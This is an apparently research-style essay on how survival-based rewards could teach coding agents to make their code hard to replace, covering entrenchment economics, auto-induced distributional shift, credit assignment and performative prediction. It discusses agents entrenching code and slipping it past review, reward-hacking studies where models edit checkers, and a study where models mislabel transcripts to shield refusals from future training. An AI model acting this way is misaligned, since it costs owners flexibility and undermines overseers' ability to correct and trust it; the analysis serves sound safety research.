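Let v be the value of a piece of code to its owner and c the cost of replacing it, in the same units. Suppose an alternative worth A appears, such as a colleague's rewrite or a free library. Switching would leave the owner with A − c, and keeping the old code leaves v, so a sensible maintainer switches only if A exceeds v + c.

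Suppose A is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. As long as v + c is no more than 10, the old code survives with probability

S = (v + c)/10

An agent that receives a reward of 1 if its code survives and 0 if it doesn't will receive S on average. Adding one unit of either v or c raises this average by 0.1.

The owner's expected value is different:

E = v·(v + c)/10 + ∫ (a − c)/10 da, with a running from v + c to 10

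The first term covers the times when the maintainer keeps the old code. The integral covers the alternatives good enough to adopt, and it comes to ((10 − c)² − v²)/20. Adding the two gives

E = v + (10 − v − c)²/20

So the owner has the value of the existing code, plus something for the chance of replacing it with better code. Here are three versions of the date module, with illustrative numbers:

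| Case | Date module | v | c | Survival probability | Owner's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain function | 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 6.45 |
| 2 | Bundle | 6 | 3 | 0.9 | 6.05 |
| 3 | Better plain function | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.05 |

In case 1, the maintainer switches when A is above 7, which happens 30% of the time. Those alternatives are worth 8.5 on average, or 7.5 after subtracting 1 for the work of switching, which is 1.5 more than the old code. Being able to switch therefore adds 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 on average to the 6 the owner already has.

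Cases 2 and 3 earn the agent the same reward, although case 3 is worth 2 more to the owner. Compared with case 1, the agent gains 0.2 in both, while the owner loses 0.40 in case 2 and gains 1.60 in case 3. Very bad code can earn the same reward. With v = 2 and c = 7, the module survives 90% of the time but is worth only 2.05 to the owner.

Half of the owner's 0.40 loss in case 2 comes from alternatives worth between 7 and 9, which the company no longer adopts. The other half comes from alternatives above 9, which it still adopts but at a higher cost. Adding the bundle causes the whole loss, and the maintainer's later decisions are all correct. For example, once the bundle is in place, switching to a rival worth 8 would leave the company with 5, so the maintainer is right to keep the bundle.

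Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treat the ability to replace part of a design as a real option, meaning a chance to act later without an obligation to do so. They argue that its value depends on how much better a new version might be, the cost of experimenting, and how far other parts have to conform to the one being replaced. In the model above, the option is worth (10 − v − c)²/20, which falls as c rises.

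The even spread of A keeps the arithmetic simple, but the main result holds for any distribution. The chance of survival depends only on the sum v + c, so the agent earns the same from a unit of either. This does assume that the maintainer weighs the two equally. A unit of c would be worth less to the agent if the maintainer underestimated the trouble of switching, and more if the maintainer were very afraid of breaking the tax reports.

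### The cheaper way to raise the score

If a unit of v earns the same reward as a unit of c, a reward-maximising agent will raise whichever takes less effort. Suppose raising v by one unit takes 3 units of effort and raising c by one unit takes 1. Moving from case 1 to case 3 then takes 6 units of effort, while moving from case 1 to case 2 takes 2, for the same gain in reward. If each further unit takes more effort than the last, the agent will raise both until the next unit of v takes as much effort as the next unit of c.

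Raising c, the cost of replacement, probably often takes less effort than making the code more valuable. The agent may have to anticipate that the company will expand to Britain to make the date module more valuable, but it may be able to make the module harder to replace just by skipping the work that keeps code easy to replace. In that case, raising c saves the agent work.

Economists have studied this kind of problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a job has several parts, incentive pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. Its example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expect will lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The case for rewarding the measured part of a job weakens as the neglected parts become harder to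 measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

A survival reward goes up when code gets harder to replace. This is a worse problem than the one with the teachers' test scores, which leave out creative thinking but don't go up when students have less of it. Survival is more like accounting figures that a manager can manipulate, a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also allows for.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by their distortion and their risk. Survival has plenty of both. Some modules disappear because the company drops a product, which is a source of risk that averaging over thousands of repositories would smooth out. Averaging would not remove the distortion, which is the credit for the replacement cost c, because every repository's score includes it.

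### Does hard-to-replace code last longer in practice?

The best direct evidence concerns coupling, or how much changing one part of a program forces changes in others. In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) followed a commercial software product through six major releases over 15 years. They recorded which files called functions in which others, directly or through intermediate files, and checked which files remained in the next release.

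Tightly coupled files were "harder to kill", in the study's words. Between the second and third releases, the company kept 60% of its files overall. It kept 148 of the 189 files with many links in both directions, but only 1 of the 24 with few links in either. Incoming links seemed to matter most. The company kept 10 of the 14 files that many others relied on but that relied on few themselves, and only 11 of the 57 that relied on many others but that few relied on. The date module, with its forty dependent files, fits this pattern.

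One objection is that tightly coupled files are the important ones, so they may have lasted because of their value. MacCormack and colleagues accept that such files are usually more important, but reply that designers should then be keener to replace them as technology improves. That reply isn't decisive, since the important files may also have been very good. In the model, survival depends on v + c, so survival data alone can't separate the two.

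Their maintenance data are more useful. In the final release, a highly connected old file had a predicted 52% chance of gaining new links to other old files, compared with 2% for a file with few connections. The company was still reworking the connected files, which suggests that it kept them partly because they were too hard to replace.

But those edits would hurt an agent whose reward counts unmodified lines. Coupling seems to protect a file from removal much better than it protects the lines inside from editing. A survival reward would therefore encourage coupling most strongly if it counted whole files or functions, or if small edits did not reduce it. The study also covers only one product, although MacCormack and colleagues say that analyses of other software gave similar results of varying strength.

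### Managers who make themselves irreplaceable

People had this incentive long before coding agents did. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes a secretary who keeps records or computer files in a way that is very hard for anyone else to figure out, using the employer's resources to become irreplaceable. The paper is mainly about chief executives, who can do the same with the firm's investments.

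In their model, a manager invests an amount I in something they are especially good at running, such as a railroad. The firm is then worth

V_inc = α_inc·B(I) − p·I

before paying the manager. Here α_inc is the manager's ability, B(I) is the profit per unit of ability, and p is the price of a unit of investment. B rises with I, but by less and less. Under a replacement with ability α_alt, who invests a further amount J, the firm would be worth

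V_alt = α_alt·B(I + J) − p·(I + J)

Shleifer and Vishny assume that the investment is irreversible, so J can't be negative, and that the current manager is better at running it, so α_inc is greater than α_alt. The replacement manager would have wanted a smaller railroad but can't undo the purchase, and so sets J to zero.

The board negotiates the manager's pay after the money is spent. By then the cost p·I is gone whoever is in charge, so the board looks only at how much more the firm earns under this manager than under the next best one. That gap is (α_inc − α_alt)·B(I), and pay is an increasing function f of it. The manager also owns a small share s of the firm, and so chooses I to maximise

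s·[α_inc·B(I) − p·I] + (1 − s)·f((α_inc − α_alt)·B(I))

At the best choice for the manager, a little more investment makes no difference:

s·[α_inc·B′(I) − p] + (1 − s)·f′·(α_inc − α_alt)·B′(I) = 0

B′ and f′ are the extra profit and the extra pay from a small increase. The first bracket is zero at I*, the investment that is best for the firm, but the second term is still positive because a bigger railroad widens the gap between the manager and any replacement. So the manager keeps investing beyond I* until the loss on their own shares cancels the gain in pay.

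As an invented example, let B(I) = 2√I and p = 1, with an ability of 4 for the manager and 3 for the replacement. The manager owns a tenth of the firm and captures a tenth of any increase in the gap. The best investment is 16, which makes the firm worth 16. The manager invests about 24, which makes it worth 15.2. The firm loses 0.81 so that the manager can earn an extra 0.18. Shleifer and Vishny make the general point that pursuing fairly small rewards can cause large waste.

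Much of this applies to coding agents. The manager overinvests because the money belongs to the shareholders, and an agent likewise gives up future flexibility that belongs to the company. Irreversibility matters in both cases. Building a specialised factory that can be sold only at a heavy loss entrenches a manager, but hiring workers doesn't, because a successor can fire them. Similarly, a module is harder to delete when forty other files depend on it than when none do.

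In the basic model, only the manager's shares discourage entrenchment, and a coding agent owns none of the codebase. Its other rewards could partly discourage entrenchment. But a reward for passing tests increases the agent's gain from raising v without reducing its gain from raising c, so the agent would still benefit from raising c when that takes little effort.

The analogy with managers is weaker in how the benefit arrives. Managers bargain for pay, and they can get more only if the board recognises that it needs them. A survival reward involves no negotiation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so the agent can benefit without anyone realising that the company has come to depend on its code.

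Ability also plays a different role. A manager in the model entrenches by expanding a business they run better than anyone else. This resembles an author-specific advantage, where the agent that wrote some code, or its successor, can change it more easily than others can. The c in the simple model doesn't require such an advantage, so the bundle can survive even if its author would find it as tedious to replace as everyone else does.

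Shleifer and Vishny admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out that managers make these investments simply because they enjoy them. Similarly, an agent's code may be hard to replace only because it was written carelessly, though retraining the agent without the survival reward can help show whether the reward is the cause.

### Entrenchment without a plan

An agent can learn to make its code harder to replace without calculating any of this, and without having a concept of a maintainer or a wish to obstruct one. Suppose that, across many similar jobs, a model writes the plain function half the time and the bundle half the time, with v = 6 for both. The plain function earns 0.7 on average and the bundle earns 0.9. Training that compares each score with the overall average of 0.8 gives the bundle +0.1 and the plain function −0.1, so the model gradually writes more bundles.

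Something similar happens to human-written code without any training. Mahesh Balakrishnan argues in *Three Laws of Software Complexity* that well-designed systems tend to turn into badly designed ones because a well-designed system is easy to change. People keep changing it until some change makes it hard to change, and then it stays that way. In his example, a database has a clean boundary around its storage software. Someone adds a command that only that storage software supports, and the company can no longer easily switch to another kind.

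Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of plain functions (case 1) and bundles (case 2), and each module faces five possible replacements, one after another. About 17% of the plain functions and 59% of the bundles would survive all five. Bundles would then make up 78% of the original modules still in use, although nobody set out to favour them. A survival reward would add to this effect by teaching the model to write more of the kind of code that lasted.

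Intentions could still affect how far this goes. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that rote habits are probably less dangerous than motives such as wanting a high reward or deployment, partly because habits depend more on familiar circumstances. A model with only a habit of writing bundles would keep writing them, while one that wanted its code to survive could look for new ways to protect it.

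### Long enough for a rival to appear

Training strengthens entrenchment only if four conditions hold. The agent has to try a change that makes its code harder to replace, and reviewers have to approve it. The reward then has to cover a period in which someone might replace the code, and training has to credit that change for the code's survival. Each condition is open to reasonable objection.

The objection to the first is that the reward window is too short. If a rival appears within the window only one time in ten, the plain function survives 97% of the time and the bundle 99%, so the advantage falls from 0.2 to 0.02. By the usual statistical standards, telling the two designs apart would take about 60 modules of each kind if every module faced a rival, and about 760 if one in ten did. Jackson and colleagues report that even Composer's short-term reward is noisy enough to need large batches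 of data. The evidence on coupling comes from releases about three years apart on average.

This objection is strong for rewards that arrive within hours but weaker for a 21-day window, especially in a busy repository. A large developer could easily collect far more than 760 examples, and training can start to favour bundles before there is enough data to establish that they last longer. A short window also reduces the agent's reward for raising v. Developers who lengthen the window to measure quality better will strengthen both incentives.

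### Tracing survival back to a design choice

Even if the bundle lasts longer, the reward may not reinforce the decision to write it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Common methods give every token in a run the same credit. In one setup for fixing software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, so the choice of what the date module returns would get the same credit as thousands of irrelevant choices.

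Rewarding survival makes this even harder. Training often compares several attempts at the same task, but a company will merge only one of four date modules, so it never finds out how long the other three would have lasted. Zhang shows that a fair comparison requires restoring the same starting point, changing one action, and keeping the conditions the same afterwards. A company can restore a repository to its state on merge day, but it can't repeat the next three weeks of its staff's work under the same conditions.

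These problems slow learning but don't necessarily prevent it. If bundles tend to last longer across many projects, the irrelevant choices will average out and the bundle will keep some credit. Methods for assigning credit are also improving. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decides how much separate credit to give each step from the probability the model assigned to its own response there. Its method had the highest average success rates among those compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. Under a survival reward, a method like this could help an agent learn which choices make code hard to remove as readily as which choices make it good.

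Credit assignment also limits which kinds of entrenchment the reward can reinforce. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may span several conversations. If the survival reward covers only the session in which the agent wrote the module, it can't reinforce a later decision to reject a rival's pull request. It could if the developer pooled the rewards for writing and reviewing.

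### Stumbling on the tactic

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen something a model never does. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this limit in *Countdown-Code*. They gave small models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing either file. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

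The researchers then trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several now began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two peaked at cheating on 80–90% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, still almost never cheated.

Other experiments help models find exploits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, put hints about exploits in the instructions in order to study models that exploit faulty tests. Without hints, an agent might never discover an elaborate way of entrenching its code. Once a model finds an exploit during training, though, the behavior can quickly become common. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could pass by writing its own test-running function, which the grader accepted as long as it ran without an error. By the end of training, the model was cheating 49.8%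 of the time.

Exploration seems to be the easiest condition to meet for simple entrenchment. Returning a custom bundle of dates is an ordinary design decision, unlike rewriting the checker. Tests by Zhu and colleagues showed that models already make such choices without a survival reward. Models also learned to program from human code, much of which is hard to replace.

### Getting past review

The last objection is that a competent reviewer would see the bundle and ask for something simpler. Code is easier to inspect than a chief executive's strategy, because a reviewer can read every line of the date module before merging it. Shleifer and Vishny, by contrast, assume that boards often lack the information to judge an investment, and that even years later it can be hard to tell whether a manager overpaid for a company by 10%.

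But a reviewer can't tell from reading the lines how many files will depend on them in six months. MacCormack and colleagues argue that managers probably invest too little in keeping software modular, because the future costs of tight coupling are harder to calculate and notice than its immediate benefits. A reviewer with a working module and a deadline is in much the same position.

How well review deters the agent from writing a bundle also depends on what happens to rejected code. If a rejected bundle earns nothing, writing one gives a higher average reward than the 0.7 for the plain function only if reviewers catch fewer than 22% of bundles. But reviewers usually ask for changes. If the agent can replace a rejected bundle with the plain function and still earn 0.7, trying the bundle first gives a higher average reward unless reviewers catch every bundle or the revision itself carries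 a large enough penalty.

Developers could train against the entrenchment they find. Redwood Research warns that training against visible misbehaviour in general can favour misbehaviour that developers don't notice. For example, if reviewers learn to reject custom date bundles, the only designs that still earn extra reward for being hard to replace will be the ones reviewers overlook.

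## When a learner gains by changing its own future inputs

A coding agent that works in one repository for months often has to work with code it wrote earlier. If it wrote the bundled date module in March, its April tasks start from a codebase where dozens of files unpack that bundle. It may do those tasks better than a second agent would, because the bundle follows the first agent's conventions. So even without a survival reward, an agent could raise its later scores by leaving behind a repository that suits it.

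Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of feedback in much simpler learners. They found that some training methods produce learners that give up reward now to get easier inputs later, even when each update uses only the present reward.

### Shifts that a learner causes

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a system receives. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data will receive data from snowy roads in winter, regardless of what it predicts. Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions, as its designers wanted, or by driving away the users whose clicks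 are hard to predict, which they did not want.

ADS can be useful. A good collision warning makes collisions rarer, which changes the system's data as its designers intended. ADS can also happen when nothing rewards it. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text from earlier models and found that their output drifted away from the human data. How far it drifted depended on which human dataset they started with.

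Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish the shift from the incentive to cause it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

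If some users are easier to predict than others, the news recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. Training that scores one click at a time can hide this incentive, but comparing whole recommenders after a month could reveal it, because their users will have changed by then. Even so, a recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because learning which articles drive people away is too difficult.

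Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, so a careless agent may still write bundles.

### A prediction problem with a side effect

Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both follow bell curves centred on zero:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

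The second entry in each bracket is the variance, which measures how widely the numbers spread. The state s is 0 or 1. If the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, s is 0 in the next round, and otherwise it is 1.

The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers in any single round is 0. With those predictions, s stays at 1 and the two squared errors add up to σ² + 1 on average. If the learner instead predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂, its average squared error on y₂ rises from 1 to about 1.25, but from the next round on, y₁ is always 0 and the learner can predict it perfectly. The total is then about 1.25, which is less than σ² + 1 whenever σ² is above 0.25.

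The learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent should pass, because each update reduces only the current error and so pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards 0.

### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the other player is the learner itself one round earlier. The reward is

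R = I(previous move was cooperate) − ½·I(current move is cooperate) − ½

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. That gives four possible rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −½. But the learner can't see its previous move, and training uses a discount factor of 0, so future rewards count for nothing. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect. Defecting counts as passing, even though cooperation sounds like the better behaviour, because cooperation in this test represents sacrificing present performance to change one's own future situation.

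### Adding a second layer of selection

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The ordinary training is the inner loop and the copying is the outer loop.

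With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, although their rewards were unchanged. They failed only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds of copying were short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to spread it.

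One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period. Suppose T is 10 and the outer loop compares learners by their reward in the tenth round. A steady cooperator gets 0 in that round and a steady defector gets −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a different outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. Learners again cooperated, but only when T was more than 1.

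That can't fully explain the cooperation, because population-based training also produced it when T was 1. The other explanation is that a learner's present policy is correlated with its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in better states.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets ½ because its previous move was cooperative. The outer loop then copies it over another agent. In the next round, the copy gets ½ for the same reason, while the original gets −½ because its previous move was to defect. The outer loop copies the best agent over the worst, which just replaces one defector with another. In the following round, both defectors get −½ and the three cooperators still get 0, so selection starts to favour cooperation.

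### Cooperation without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action, here as the average so far, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment it chose at random 10% of the time. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would usually defect.

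But an agent that mostly follows its current favourite makes the same move many times in a row. Suppose 93% of its cooperative moves follow another cooperative move, and 57% of its defections follow another defection:

Cooperate: 0.93 × 0 + 0.07 × (−1) = −0.07

Defect: 0.57 × (−½) + 0.43 × ½ = −0.07

The estimates are now equal. If the estimate for defecting rises above the one for cooperating, the agent soon defects several times in a row, which brings that estimate back down. With these percentages, the agent would cooperate 86% of the time, since it must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back.

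The experiment looked much like this. In 3 of the first 5 runs, agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. But the result was fairly fragile, since only 10 of all 30 runs failed, and Krueger and colleagues had to start each agent with an invented memory of a bad defection and a cooperative previous move. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect.

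In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith tentatively explains why policy gradients, the methods used in most training of coding agents, usually avoid this trap. They reinforce whichever action did better within an episode, without reinforcing the policy that led to a good starting position. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that training ignores anything after the end of what a developer calls an episode. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actually penalises a model for failing to optimise, which may be longer than one conversation or task.

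### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The more users of that type like the top article, the more likely they are to come back. Showing an article also increases their interest in its topic, whether or not they liked the article.

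These rules guarantee that any recommender will change its users, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase that change. This training made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it chooses articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed their users more than those without it, and at low accuracy they changed them less. This suggests that only fairly capable learners respond to the incentive. But the simulation is crude, and the pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed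 faster than their interests.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and rotates every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed order. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to an environment before the outer loop compares the learners.

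In the game, a learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner in that environment gets the extra point. Cooperating therefore helps a competitor, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation. In both tests, context swapping reduced cooperation (which in the first test meant predicting above 0.5) to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

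Context swapping failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuited to that environment. Once the users in different copies of the simulation have diverged, the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another.

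### Today's commit and tomorrow's task

A repository keeps its state from one task to the next, much as the game does, so the code an agent commits today is the code tomorrow's task starts from. This doesn't happen in much of the training described earlier, because each attempt starts from a fresh copy of a problem and whatever the agent writes is discarded afterwards. It does happen in training on real users' sessions, because the user's project is still there the next day.

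Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of its sessions. One version of it habitually sets up private conventions, which lowers its success rate in the current session by 5 percentage points but raises it in the next session in the same repository by 10. Training that scores each session separately and compares attempts from the same starting code will discourage the habit. But if the company gives each version its own repositories for a month, the version with the habit will succeed 85% of the time after its first session and look better.

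Choosing checkpoints by how long their edits persist could therefore act as an outer loop, even if every update uses only immediate feedback. This is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues studied small artificial learners, not coding agents. The inference would apply to a company that trains on reactions within the hour, as Cursor mostly does with Composer, and then keeps the checkpoint whose edits have persisted best after several weeks.

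Choosing between checkpoints probably exerts much weaker pressure than using a survival reward directly in training. The outer loop in the experiments needed many learners and frequent copying, whereas a company may compare only two or three candidates at a time. Carlsmith also thinks outer loops may select much less strongly than gradient descent. But Krueger and colleagues selected for ordinary performance, which cooperation improved only indirectly, whereas entrenchment would directly improve the results of a company that selects for persistence.

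An agent may score well in a repository full of its own conventions because of those conventions, rather than because of anything it did that day. A company that compares raw scores across repositories could mistake this advantage for good work. Starting every version from the same code would remove the advantage from the day's scores.

### Rotating agents across repositories

A company could apply context swapping by sending a different version of its agent to each repository every session. How well this works depends on who benefits from the code left behind. The table extends the example above to two versions that either stay in their own repositories or take turns in shared ones. In every row, the habit loses the agent 5 points in the current session, and its other effect lasts for one session.

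| Effect of the habit on the next session | Own repositories: without habit / with habit | Taking turns: without habit / with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 points for any version | 80% / 85% | 90% / 75% |
| Adds 10 points only for versions that share the habit | 80% / 85% | 80% / 75% |
| Takes 10 points from versions that lack the habit | 80% / 75% | 70% / 75% |

In the first row, taking turns works as it did in the unit tests, because the benefit goes to a competitor. Taking turns also removes the author-specific advantage that the habit creates in the second row.

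The third row is a problem because a version that makes code confusing for others comes out ahead when a rival has to work there next, even though it gains nothing in its own repositories. Using more versions helps if the habit is rare. When only one of eleven versions has the habit, the other ten average 79%, so the habit no longer does best. But it regains its advantage if more than half of the versions that an agent might follow have it. The unit tests couldn't reveal this problem, because a cooperative move in the game helps whichever learner comes next.

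Rotation also does little to counter the incentive created by a reward for survival itself. In the unit tests, a learner that moves on stops benefiting from its earlier actions, but a coding agent that moves to another company's repository still gets credit for every week that its old date module stays in place. To prevent this, the company would have to stop crediting agents for code in repositories they had left, which would remove most of the survival reward.

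The versions also need to differ from one another. Successive checkpoints of one model share most of their habits, so an agent that moves to a new repository may find code there that already suits it. Repositories can also affect each other, which breaks context swapping's assumption that environments are separate. If an agent changes a library that fifty projects use, it can benefit from the change in any of them.

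Rotation also has drawbacks. Repositories differ even more than the simulated groups of readers did, and an agent that never stays in one can't learn much about it. The first row of the table also describes good engineering, such as clear documentation or a refactoring that makes the next change easier. Rotation would remove the agent's incentive to do that work along with its incentive to entrench. A company could reward such work separately, but it would have to measure how much the work helped.

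### Later tests on language models

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes running the game on language models. A consequence-blind system doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. The post reports no results and explains why they would be hard to interpret. The test evaluates training methods, so a finished model must first be given a goal. If a prompt supplies the goal, the result may depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards in the game would be more direct, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training data. It might also recognise the test, since the paper is probably in that data too.

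Training a language model over several attempts at a task doesn't necessarily create the problem. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent can learn from a transcript of its earlier attempts, but the environment resets each time, so changes the agent makes to it don't carry over to the next attempt.

More recent evidence shows that models sometimes do act on the later effects of their output. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the models that transcripts with that label would serve as negative examples to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in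 74.4% of 90 calls. When the researchers told it instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would serve as the negative examples, it gave the wrong label in only 3.3%.

The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors. Some models' reasoning also included this explanation. But the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as refusing to help with mass surveillance. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of calls under the original prompt. A stricter definition of compliance also cut the error rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid label.

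This experiment is about the training of future models, not a learner's own future inputs, and a model that acts to protect refusals it judges right may not do the same for a date module. The experiment still shows that a model can act on a later consequence because its prompt mentions one, without first learning to do so from rewards in that task. If a coding agent were told in its instructions that the company tracks how long its code lasts, it might take that into account from its first session.

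## When forecasts of survival help bring it about

A company that tracks how long its code lasts can also train a model to forecast it. Suppose the model gives the date module a 90% chance of still being in use next year. A maintainer who reads this may put off a planned rewrite, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) is about predictions that influence the outcome they predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

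Predictions can also prevent what they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast that a patient will be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Similarly, a maintainer who reads that the date module will probably be deleted soon might give up on it or fix it.

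### Stable and optimal forecasts

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. Its performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

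Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss, such as squared error. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

A model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data its own deployment would produce.

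Suppose the model is a single number θ, the forecast probability that a module will survive the year. Maintainers see the forecast and keep the module with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. These numbers are invented, but they make the difference easy to see:

| Forecast | Modules that survive | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

If the company retrains on what happened, its next forecast is the share of modules that survived. A forecast of 0.2 leads to 40% survival, so the next forecast is 0.4, followed by 0.5 and 0.55. The forecasts settle at 0.6, which is stable because 60% of modules then survive.

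Forecasting a survival probability of 1 is optimal even though it overstates survival by 20 percentage points. The forecast raises the survival rate to 80%, and the model gets a better score because each module's outcome is then less uncertain.

This depends on the forecast being self-fulfilling. If maintainers instead kept modules with probability 0.9 − 0.5θ, retraining would still settle at a forecast of 0.6, with an error of 0.240. The optimal forecast would be 0.575, but its error would be hardly better, at 0.239.

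### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope can change as the data or parameters change. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards away from its minimum. When γ is large, the best model is firmly pinned down, and a shift in the data moves it less.

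In the example, ε is 0.5, and β and γ are both 2. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by εβ/γ, which is 0.5.

Retraining can also make forecasts alternate between two values without settling. Suppose maintainers rewrite every module with a forecast of at least 0.5, because they expect to be stuck with it, and leave the others alone. If the forecast is 1 for every module, they rewrite them all, so the next forecast is 0. Maintainers then keep everything, and the forecast returns to 1. Each forecast has a squared error of 1, whereas always forecasting 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25.

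The proof also assumes a well-behaved loss, which large neural networks generally don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that relaxes this assumption. Some results establish only approximate stability. Others put the conditions on a model's outputs instead of its parameters, which makes them easier for neural networks to satisfy.

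When predictions have little influence, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. In the example, the maximum is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. When predictions have more influence, the two models can be far apart, and retraining may never find the one with the lowest risk.

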